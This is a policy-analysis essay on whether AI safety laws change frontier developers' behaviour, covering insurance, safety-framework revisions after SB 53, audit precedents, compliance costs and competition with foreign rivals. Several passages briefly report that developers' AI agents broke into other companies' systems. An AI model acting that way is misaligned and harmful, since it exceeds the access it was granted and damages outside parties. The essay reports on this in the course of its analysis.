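Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm it couldn't pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, so society should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But a company with $50 billion of assets can't lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It would reject a $100 million precaution that was well worth it for society. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Liability also does little to deter a catastrophe that would leave no working courts.

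Compulsory insurance can fix part of this. If the law makes a company buy $10 billion of cover and the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount is 0.5 percent, the insurer has to charge at least $50 million a year. If better testing would halve the risk and the insurer could verify this, the premium could fall by $25 million. The company then has a reason to spend up to $25 million a year on testing, even if no regulator requires it. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI insurers will come to tie premiums to specific safety practices, as cyber insurers do.

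Insurance also weakens a company's own reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it. They can leave part of each loss with the company, inspect its safety work, base its premium on its own risk, or refuse to cover it. Some insurers have funded safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. Others have set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged companies to hide information and meet requirements only on paper.

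Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurance can add the most for catastrophes that harm people other than the customer, because the market does little to prevent them. He expects insurance to fall short without government intervention and proposes a mandate limited to catastrophic risks. One specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers. Ideally, the developers would own it as a mutual, so each would help pay for the others' accidents and they would have a reason to watch one another. The mandate would not let a developer use an insurer that it owns and that covers no one else, because the developer would effectively still bear the risk.

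Insurance premiums give a company no reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds what insurers can cover. Insurance can also make it harder to learn from accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and hide the findings of an investigation, because a record of what went wrong could help someone sue. There is evidence of this in cyber insurance. The paper therefore favours laws that make companies disclose what they find. It also warns against giving a company blanket immunity because it has a safety certificate, since the company would then have little financial reason to prevent harm the certificate didn't cover.

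### Box-ticking and minimums

Critics of regulation often object that companies will do only what the law literally requires. The objection has some force, because avoiding a penalty may be different from avoiding harm. Suppose the law in the two-company example requires each company to file a safety report that costs 1, with an expected penalty of 24 for not filing it. Both companies file the report and still go fast. Each ends up with 25, slightly less than without the law, and the risk of an accident is the same.

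*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how heavy fines under the EU's AI Act could push companies to obey the letter of the law, while the cost of compliance pushes them to get round as much of it as they can. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. Frontier developers can easily afford €400,000, but they still have an incentive to avoid a serious safety assessment because of the delay it would cause.

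Requiring a safe result instead of a document should leave less room for this, although regulators can weaken such a duty through their guidance on it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), regulators are often lenient when something goes wrong at a firm that followed their guidance, and ask it only to fix the problem for the future. In practice the duty becomes one of due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but falls well short of guaranteeing the result. This is fair to a company that did its best, but once a company has followed the guidance, spending more gives it little extra legal protection.

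A legal minimum may become the most that any company does. In Laufer and colleagues' example, safety fell from 0.50 to 0.49, the minimum the law required. A company might also cut back on safety because customers treat compliance as proof of safety and no longer reward anything better. The state-of-the-art requirement in the EU's Code of Practice should raise the minimum when the best companies improve. But it also gives each company a reason not to improve, since any advance may become a duty for it as well as its rivals.

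A legal minimum can reduce harm even if companies treat it as a maximum. In the earlier example, three companies' safeguards block 95, 80 and 60 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon. Suppose a law brings all three to 80. An attacker who can choose between the models will use the one with the weakest safeguards, so the share of attempts blocked rises from 60 to 80 percent, even though the most careful company has lowered its standard. This reasoning doesn't apply to accidents, which can happen at any of the companies. If the most careful company also has the most capable model, its lower standard could cause more harm than the least careful company's higher standard prevents.

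## Evidence on whether mandates do more than promises

Economic models can only predict how companies will respond to a legal duty. There is little evidence yet of how AI companies have responded, because the EU's duties for their models took effect only in August 2025 and California's SB 53 only in January 2026. The best evidence so far comes from the companies' safety frameworks, because outsiders can compare successive versions.

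### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

SB 53 doesn't seem to have increased the number of companies with a safety framework. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version and also found twelve developers. Most of them probably started because of the promises made in Seoul in 2024.

The EU's duties may have had an effect that outsiders can't see. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains, companies that sign the Code of Practice supply their frameworks to the AI Office, while California makes large developers publish theirs. A mandate should make the most difference to companies that were doing little before. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of real-world compliance cases, gives the example of the French developer Mistral, whose documentation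 for its 2023 and 2024 models contained benchmark scores but few details of safety testing. Mistral has since signed the Code, which commits it to writing and following a framework.

Anthropic produced a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Zhu notes that the framework's promise to explain updates follows the statute's wording almost exactly. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. A company that keeps its more ambitious promises in such a document can probably break them without violating SB 53, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

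Zhu also traced what happened to each commitment in twelve revisions by seven companies. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what would trigger action or how firm the obligation was. Adding up the figures for the individual revisions gives these totals:

| | Before 1 January 2026 | After 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions traced | 6 | 6 |
| Existing commitments weakened, removed or moved to another document | 113 | 117 |
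| Existing commitments strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |

Companies mostly loosened their existing commitments in both periods. Before SB 53 took effect, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them, compared with 72 percent afterwards. The number of new commitments more than doubled to 121, but Meta alone added 57 of them. Meta may have been responding to SB 53, which requires a framework to cover ten topics, though the timing alone can't establish that. Zhu's count for the South Korean company Naver is also too high, because its earlier framework is now publicly available only as an English summary. Excluding both companies leaves 55 new commitments in four revisions in the later period, compared with 52 in six in the earlier one.

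These totals give a minor promise the same weight as a major one. They also count as losses some changes that may have made a commitment more binding. When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits to the compliance framework, where the state may be able to enforce them. In the same revision, it dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it didn't mention this in its published explanation.

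Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn about each change, and its direction, from the company's own account of the revision. Companies failed to clearly identify 60 percent of the material changes they made before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent of those they made afterwards. xAI gave no account of its June 2026 version, which made 44 material changes. SB 53 requires companies to justify material modifications but doesn't define them, so these omissions aren't necessarily violations, but there is little evidence here that the requirement has had much effect.

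Zhu warns that there are too few revisions to support a causal claim. AI models also did much of the coding, no second person checked it independently, and the coders often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change clearly. The difference between 60 and 67 percent could easily be noise. The finding that companies mostly weaken their commitments is more reliable, because it also appeared when different models coded a sample.

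### Testing, incident reports and staff

Some outside scrutiny has grown without a law requiring it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined from inside the company how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that most of this evidence was withheld.

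Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This promise goes well beyond what California requires. Anthropic may be preparing for the Illinois audits, trying to influence Congress, or acting on its own view of the danger, and outsiders can't tell which from its behaviour.

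The law's effect on incident reporting may be clearer. The AI Act already required developers to report serious incidents when OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their agents' break-ins, before the public knew. But there is no public count of incident reports from before and after the duty began, and California will have no earlier figures to compare with its first annual summary.

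There doesn't appear to be a comparable record of safety staff across the companies either. The law firm ZwillGen's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence*, says SB 53 might require developers to overhaul their transparency and risk policies and combine them in one framework. That sounds like work for lawyers and compliance staff more than for alignment researchers, so a rise in headcount wouldn't necessarily mean more safety research.

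The effect of any single law is hard to isolate because so much changed at once. Within about a year, the same few companies came under the EU's duties and then SB 53, while they trained models with serious hacking abilities and their agents broke into other companies' systems. A good study would compare similar companies on either side of a legal threshold, such as SB 53's $500 million in revenue, but there are probably too few frontier developers for that.

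### What Anthropic tells investors

If a company invested in safety early because it expected a law, its investors would want to know. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calculates that the risk section takes up about 30 percent of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. Chakravorti complains that the section counts harm to the public only where it might become a cost to Anthropic, but that narrow focus is useful for judging the argument that companies invest early because they expect a law.

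Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the rules it advocates could increase its compliance burden and "slow our growth relative to competitors". Anthropic also says that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face, and that policymakers may not adopt the approaches it supports.

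These warnings fit poorly with the idea that safety spending is an early payment for what the law may later require. A company that had already paid for most of a law's requirements should expect the law to slow its rivals more than itself. However, companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so Anthropic may privately expect regulation to give it an advantage. The warnings show only that it considers a disadvantage plausible enough to mention.

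EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports an estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. Gan calculated that everything except serving paying customers took 73 percent of computing power. If research took the same share at Anthropic, safety would have received a little over 4 percent of the company's total. That is close to the 5 percent in Gan's illustrative scenario, though the 6 and 73 percent figures cover different periods.

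Each percentage point of Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power is worth billions of dollars. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion, so one percent is about $8 billion. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report a narrower figure of $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, one percent of which is more than $4 billion.

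A single week's figure can't show whether Anthropic increased its safety share because it expected a law. If the company published the figure every quarter, outsiders could at least see whether it changed when a law took effect. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its measurements, which include how it divides its computing power, to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development. This suggests that a rule that also bound its rivals could change how much it spends on safety. Mowshowitz similarly reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will bring in the evaluators by itself but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

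Anthropic is also a hard company to generalise from. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. One of the goals in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is for AI safety to become a universal practice "backstopped by law". The company might therefore invest in safety even if it thought a law unlikely. A rival that spent heavily on safety without such a mission would be better evidence that companies invest because they expect regulation.

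### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have had promises and mandates for long enough that researchers can measure the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Later that decade the US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and worker safety. In its early years the association didn't require checks by anyone outside the industry or penalise members that didn't follow the codes.

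King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by how toxic the chemicals were, then compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of that size and type. Members of Responsible Care didn't improve faster than other companies, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself effectively without explicit sanctions.

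Later research was more mixed. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) accounted for companies choosing whether to join the programme. They estimated that members' plants caused about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants. But their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that joining reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. The results likely differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours.

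In both the White House Accord and early Responsible Care, an industry under public pressure made promises with no penalties attached. If the comparison holds, the Accord's signatories will work hardest to prevent failures that hurt themselves, such as an agent wrecking the company's own systems, and less to prevent harm to outsiders. But the Accord requires outside auditors, which Responsible Care originally lacked. It also has only six signatories, all famous, so each has more to lose from being caught breaking its promises than a little-known chemical company did.

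The chemical industry was also much easier to study than AI is. US law makes facilities report their toxic emissions to a public database, and King and Lenox relied on it. Without that reporting mandate, researchers could not have told that the voluntary programme wasn't reducing pollution. AI has no comparable measure of the danger each company creates.

### Compulsory audits under Sarbanes-Oxley

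Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also judge whether the controls work. This is the closest precedent for an Illinois AI audit, which will also examine a company's controls and whether it follows its own procedures.

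Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could delay complying with Section 404, so Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above that limit with similar ones just below it. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, which suggests that managers had less room to overstate them. But their audit fees roughly doubled, and on balance compliance reduced the market value of small companies.

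Costs fell somewhat with experience and simpler rules. In a 2009 survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, companies with compulsory outside audits reported an average yearly cost of $2.87 million before regulators revised the requirements in 2007 and $2.33 million afterwards. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $2.33 million every 18 minutes.

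Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, studied small companies whose managers had to assess their own controls but which were exempt from having an outside auditor check the result. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. However, some of the companies reported that their controls worked when they probably didn't, and leaving the problems unfixed lost them an estimated $719 million in later earnings, so an outside check would apparently have been worth its price for the group as a whole.

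Financial auditors still miss many problems. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weaknesses at the time. AI auditing is a less mature field, so AI auditors will probably do worse at first.

The benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley may not carry over fully to AI. Accountants have detailed standards for internal controls, and AI auditors have nothing comparable. Accounting errors often come to light within a few years, but a company with poor controls against a catastrophe could look safe until one happened. Better accounts also help the shareholders who pay for the audit, whereas an AI audit mainly protects other people.

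Sarbanes-Oxley is also a much tougher law. An executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years, and Congress created a separate board to inspect the auditors. Illinois has no comparable board for AI auditors. So Sarbanes-Oxley is decent evidence that a company pays more attention to its controls when an outsider checks them and its executives are personally at risk, but weaker evidence about what an annual AI audit would achieve.

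The Act's history also shows the risk of spending early to comply. The SEC repeatedly postponed the outside audit requirement for small companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. A small company that paid to prepare for its first audit in 2005 might have ended up with better controls, but the law never required that audit.

### Whether the laws only codify existing practice

Sceptics argue that AI safety laws mostly require what leading companies already do, and SB 53's findings partly support that view. The companies also helped bring this about. Lansing points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, at least as it stood in July 2024, and endorsed the much weaker SB 53.

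Supporters of the laws have two replies. The first is that a law can bring other companies up to the leaders' standard even if the leaders don't change. *OmniCompliance-100K* reproduces the same findings, including that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The number of companies with a public framework hasn't visibly grown, but Meta's 57 new commitments are what one would expect if the laws were having this effect.

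A law can keep a company from abandoning some of its promises when competition gets harder. Under California's SB 53, a large developer risks a penalty if it stops publishing a safety framework or ignores the one it has. But the company still decides what the framework says. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it.

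EU law should make it harder for companies to back out of their safety commitments. Zhu notes that signatories of the Code of Practice have to send the AI Office each update to their safety framework within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed. The AI Office could therefore object soon after a company's framework fell behind the state of the art that the Code requires. The Office doesn't appear to have objected publicly yet.

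Zhu proposes that the law also require companies to list every material change to their frameworks and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, since a marked-up copy of the old text provides much of the information. In one Anthropic revision that Zhu checked, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries clearly identified only three. A company could still weaken its framework, but customers, employees and regulators would be more likely to notice.

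It will be hard to measure how much these laws deter companies from withdrawing their promises. A company that keeps its framework only because SB 53 requires it looks the same as one that would have kept it anyway. The clearest test would come if a state or country repealed such a law, because researchers could then see which companies stopped publishing their frameworks.

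## Whether common rules would level competition

A law that kept companies from withdrawing their safety promises could still leave a careful company worse off than its rivals. The early-payment argument assumes this won't happen, because the same rules would bind everyone and create a level playing field. But people use "level playing field" to mean several things, and a rule that achieves one of them can prevent another.

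### Three meanings of a level playing field

Some people take level competition to mean equal duties, where the law requires the same things of every developer. Others take it to mean proportionate costs, where compliance takes about the same share of each company's revenue. The early-payment argument depends on a third condition, that no company gains an advantage by being careless.

Suppose every frontier developer has to spend $20 million a year on testing and audits. That is 4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.1 percent for one that takes in $20 billion. Lawmakers could exempt the smaller company, but that company could then skip the tests and release its models sooner while competing for the same customers as its larger rival.

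| Rule | Equal duties | Proportionate costs | No reward for carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer pays for the same $20 million of tests and audits | Yes | No | Yes, if the authority enforces it against everyone |
| The same rule, with an exemption for companies below a revenue threshold | No | Closer | No, because an exempt company can skip the tests |
| Every developer uses 10 percent of its computing power for safety research | Yes | Yes | Only if companies can't relabel other work |
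| Every developer follows a safety framework that it writes itself | Yes, on paper | Depends on what each company promises | No, because a company can promise less |

California, New York and Illinois rely on frameworks that companies write for themselves, which can put a careful company at a disadvantage. Suppose one developer's framework promises eight weeks of outside testing before each release and a rival's promises two. Both obey the same law, but the careful company releases six weeks later. It also takes more legal risk, because it has more promises to break. A minimum standard for frameworks, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would narrow this gap.

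The EU's AI Act is meant to combine several of these aims. *Red Teaming AI Policy* points out that the Act's opening recitals call for a level playing field among AI providers and for putting those inside and outside the EU on the same footing. The recitals also allow some rules to vary with the size of the provider, to avoid unduly burdening small companies.

### The case for common rules

In the earlier example of two companies racing for a prize of 100, each gets 45 if a law makes both careful and 26 if both rush. Both can gain from the law even if it costs one more than the other.

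Conditions are fairly good for common rules to level competition among the largest American developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI compete for many of the same customers, and all of them seem large enough for the main duties under state law to apply. A difference of a few million dollars in compliance costs hardly matters to companies of that size. Delays matter much more, and a common rule can delay everyone equally. If one company were ready to release a model on 1 March and another on 15 March, a compulsory four-week test would move the dates to 29 March and 12 April, leaving the first company still two weeks ahead.

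A common rule can also solve a trust problem. Experts told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that no company can credibly slow down alone. The companies therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

### Where the cost estimates come from

The estimates mentioned earlier for the cost of the AI Act, 17 percent of development costs and €400,000, both derive from a study that the European Commission ordered before it proposed the Act, and neither is an estimate of a frontier developer's costs.

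*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated the cost of five planned requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight, for one average AI system, assumed to cost €170,000 to develop. Compliance came to €29,277 a year, or 17.22 percent of the development cost. The estimate for 2025 was lower, at €18,629 or about 11 percent, because companies already did some of the work and would get better at it. The study separately estimated that a company without a quality management system, a set of procedures for checking its own work, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

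The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that criticised the Act, estimated much higher costs from the same study. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller wrote that a typical small or mid-sized business using a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

CEPS, the research institute that had led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were a tenth of the total, and only where a company did none of the required work already. CEPS suspected that the think tank had reached €400,000 by adding the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance.

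The figures kept spreading after the correction. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, published a document that gave the cost of a quality management system as "at least €400,000", when that figure was the maximum. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still cited both figures in January 2026.

The original study priced something like a tool for screening job applicants. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not yet include duties for general-purpose models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training programmes for this year's frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, more than a thousand times the €170,000 in the study. Applying the 17 percent to a €500 million model would give €85 million. But Renda and colleagues reached their figure by adding up staff time and purchases for a small system, and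 that sum would be less than 0.01 percent of €500 million.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is a better guide because it looked at large general-purpose models. It estimated that developing GPT-4 required an investment of about €457 million and that complying with a strict draft of the Act would have added 0.22 percent, or roughly €1 million. The added share was 1.34 percent for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and 0.07 percent for one trained with 10^26 FLOP. The share is higher for the smaller developer because the cost of compliance less than doubles between those sizes, while the investment grows more than thirtyfold.

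The Future Society, an advocacy group, used the estimate to argue for stricter rules, and it assessed a parliamentary draft, not the final law. Its figures cover extra evaluations, documentation and quality management, but not the cost of fixing problems the evaluations find or of releasing a model late. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* warns that compliance estimates are notoriously unreliable. Still, paperwork and standard tests would have to cost many times more than estimated to affect competition between the largest developers, though a long delay could affect it much more easily.

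### Companies below the threshold

Exempting small companies keeps their costs down, but size is a poor measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues considered general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics undesirable. They also advised against using training computation alone, partly because it doesn't show how widely people use a model. Revenue thresholds can also miss a company that spends heavily before it earns much. For example, Safe Superintelligence, the start-up that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product.

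A looser safety standard can give a newcomer an advantage. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, modelled an established company and a newcomer that each train a simple statistical model. Each company labels some of its data with the answer that performs best and some with the answer that is safest. More safety data makes the model safer but reduces its performance. Both companies have to stay below a limit on unsafe behaviour to avoid damaging their reputations, but the newcomer's limit is looser because the public and regulators watch it less closely.

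The researchers calculated how much data the newcomer would need to outperform the established company, and found that a finite amount would be enough even if the established company had unlimited data. This advantage shrinks as the two safety limits get closer. With settings based on language models, halving the gap between the limits multiplies the data the newcomer needs by roughly 8, and by roughly 15 once the gap is small enough.

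So an exemption can make a market more competitive by letting newcomers be less safe. Equal standards would remove that advantage but also make it harder to challenge the largest companies. This result depends on a trade-off between safety and performance, which doesn't always exist, and the model leaves out most of what a real newcomer needs, including chips and staff.

An exemption does less harm if it ends before the newcomer becomes a serious competitor. Under the state laws, a company that passes $500 million of revenue in 2027 becomes subject to the main duties in 2028. But it could release several models before then, and it might already have won customers from rivals that spent more on safety.

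### Whether large companies want rules to hurt small ones

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a company can profit from a change that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs more. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large company's cost per unit and $4 to its smaller rivals', and the market price rises by $2. The large company then earns an extra $1 on each unit, so its total profit rises unless it loses too many sales.

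An audit is mostly a fixed cost, which usually has little direct effect on prices. A large company would gain from an audit requirement mainly if the cost drove out a rival or kept a new one from entering. If complying cost the company $20 million but removed a competitor whose customers would bring it $100 million in profit, it would be $80 million better off.

The lobbying over SB 53 doesn't fit this theory well. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. If large technology companies had seen the bill as a way to hurt small ones, their trade groups would have had a reason to support it. The bill's revenue threshold also spares the small companies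 that such a strategy would target.

The theory may fit better when leading companies support rules based on what they already do. A rival of similar size that has done less would then have to catch up. That would disadvantage the rival but also make it safer, so the leading companies' self-interest wouldn't be a good reason to reject the rules.

Small businesses worry more about the rest of the AI Act. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* argues that large model providers with compliance teams can absorb the Act's burdens while small companies can't. The alliance represents small companies and was asking for a delay, but its point about fixed costs is consistent with The Future Society's figures. The point applies less to the Act's systemic-risk duties, because few small companies can afford to train models large enough to fall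 under them.

### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), shows another way that common rules can favour large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites through 2018, the year enforcement began, and recorded which outside vendors each site used for services such as advertising and measuring visits.

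One week after enforcement began, the sites used 15 percent fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the large ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining the most. A website that shares data with a vendor takes on legal risk, and it may trust a well-known vendor more to comply. Large vendors could therefore gain customers even if compliance cost large and small vendors the same relative to their size.

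Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018 when averaged across all types of vendor, but concentration was still 6.3 percent higher in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The researchers have more confidence in the short-term results, because vendor use had been growing for years and they had no clean comparison group. Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, which may have led some websites to comply less strictly.

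Something similar could happen with AI. A bank choosing between two models might prefer the one from a developer with a published framework and an annual audit, even if the law exempted the other developer. The small, exempt company would then save money but lose customers, so it would gain less from being careless. For now this is speculation, since the first audits under state law are more than a year away.

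### Different states and uneven enforcement

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) argues that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources that developers could spend on safety, especially at start-ups and small companies. The point about start-ups is weak for existing frontier laws, because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would be stronger if other states passed laws with lower thresholds.

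Differences between states also don't clearly favour one large developer over another, because companies that sell across the country all have to meet the same combination of deadlines and audits. CSIS found, though, that frontier rules vary in which parts of the industry they cover. SB 1047, for example, would have put duties on providers of computing power and on auditors, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate only developers. This difference could matter to a company such as Google, which both develops models and sells computing power.

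Uneven enforcement can do more damage. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. It then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. A suspension of several weeks probably costs a large developer far more than the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation of SB 53. Developers with the same legal duties may still be treated differently if officials can decide case by case whose model to hold back.

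Companies that disclose more may also attract more enforcement. Suppose two developers each have ten reportable incidents, and one reports all ten while the other reports two. An authority that relies on reports will see the more honest company as more dangerous. Audits could reduce this problem if auditors checked for unreported incidents, but the Illinois audit doesn't directly cover incident reporting.

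The EU has an advantage here because the Commission alone enforces its rules for general-purpose models. The GDPR relies on national authorities, and Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 21 of 30 authorities said they lacked the resources they needed. A single enforcer can still favour some companies, but developers can't benefit from choosing the country with the weakest regulator.

### Rivals outside the law

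A developer that the law doesn't reach is a bigger problem for the early-payment argument. In the two-company example, suppose an expected penalty of 24 applies to only one company. The covered company stays careful and gets 3, while its rival rushes and gets 68. Without the law, both would have rushed and got 26, so the law leaves the covered company 23 worse off and its rival 42 better off. Other people still benefit, because only one company is adding to the risk of accidents.

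The law hurts the covered company less if the outsider is well behind. Suppose the outsider rushes regardless, but would beat a careful company only 20 percent of the time and a fast one only 5 percent. The covered company would get 80 − 5 − 12 = 63 under the law and 95 − 24 = 71 without it. The law would leave it 8 worse off instead of 23.

The most important outsiders are Chinese. Axios reported in July that American companies and policymakers feared China would take the lead if only the United States slowed down, as Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and adapt it.

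These models already compete for American customers. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, which he called fast and cheap.

A company outside American law may still take safety seriously. China's Zhipu AI signed the same safety commitments in Seoul as the leading American companies. But those commitments have no penalties, so a company bound by American law can't count on competitors outside it to keep them.

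On paper, the existing laws reach many foreign developers. The AI Act applies wherever the developer is based, and its exemption of open-source models from some documentation duties doesn't cover models with systemic risk. California's law has no exemption for foreign companies. According to Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model or starting to train one.

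Thresholds and borders limit that reach. A Chinese developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have safety duties in the EU but not under the state laws. Alibaba and Tencent easily exceed the $500 million revenue threshold, but a younger Chinese developer might not. California would also struggle to collect a fine from a covered developer with no staff or assets in the United States.

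Open weights make enforcement harder still. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but the order doesn't delete copies that customers have already downloaded. The state frontier laws don't require an American business that runs a Chinese model on its own servers to test the model or report its failures, because the business didn't train it.

The threat of losing access to a large market may work better than fines on foreign companies. The GDPR offers a hint of this. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European users cut more vendors than websites with a large share. They suggest that this was because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a website with little European business still risks a large fine. Fines under the AI Act also depend on worldwide turnover. A developer with few European customers could either comply or leave the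 EU. A smaller market has less bargaining power, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict rules in the United Kingdom might deny people there the benefits of AI without reducing global risks much.

Governments can also refuse to buy from developers that don't meet the rules. OpenAI has proposed that federal agencies stop using any frontier system that hasn't had a recognised safety evaluation. This would level competition better than a ban on Chinese models, because it would apply to any unevaluated system, wherever its developer is based. Either rule would leave most private customers free to choose an unevaluated model.

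A safety law's effect on competition depends on what it requires. An extra €1 million of tests and documents wouldn't give a Chinese developer a noticeable advantage over OpenAI, but a law that delayed every American release by three months, or reserved a quarter of computing power for safety research, might. A rival outside the law could therefore exploit a rule strong enough to force large new safety spending, so common rules are easiest to apply fairly when they require little.

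### What the companies, investors and the White House want

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* in June 2026, one day after Trump's executive order and in the week Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026). The paper asks Congress to build a federal law on the three state laws, with yearly independent audits, security for unreleased weights and protection for whistleblowers. The federal law would preempt state rules on the same risks.

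Before release, the most capable models would also need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Much of the proposal suits OpenAI. The company already has most of these duties under state law or will soon, so a federal version would cost it little and would protect it from stricter states. The proposal includes no power to block a release, which protects OpenAI's release schedule. The ban on unevaluated systems in government could exclude some cheaper competitors. OpenAI also wants tighter export controls on chips, which would slow its Chinese rivals. But a company that cared only about its costs would have little reason to ask for compulsory audits or to reject blanket protection from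 liability.

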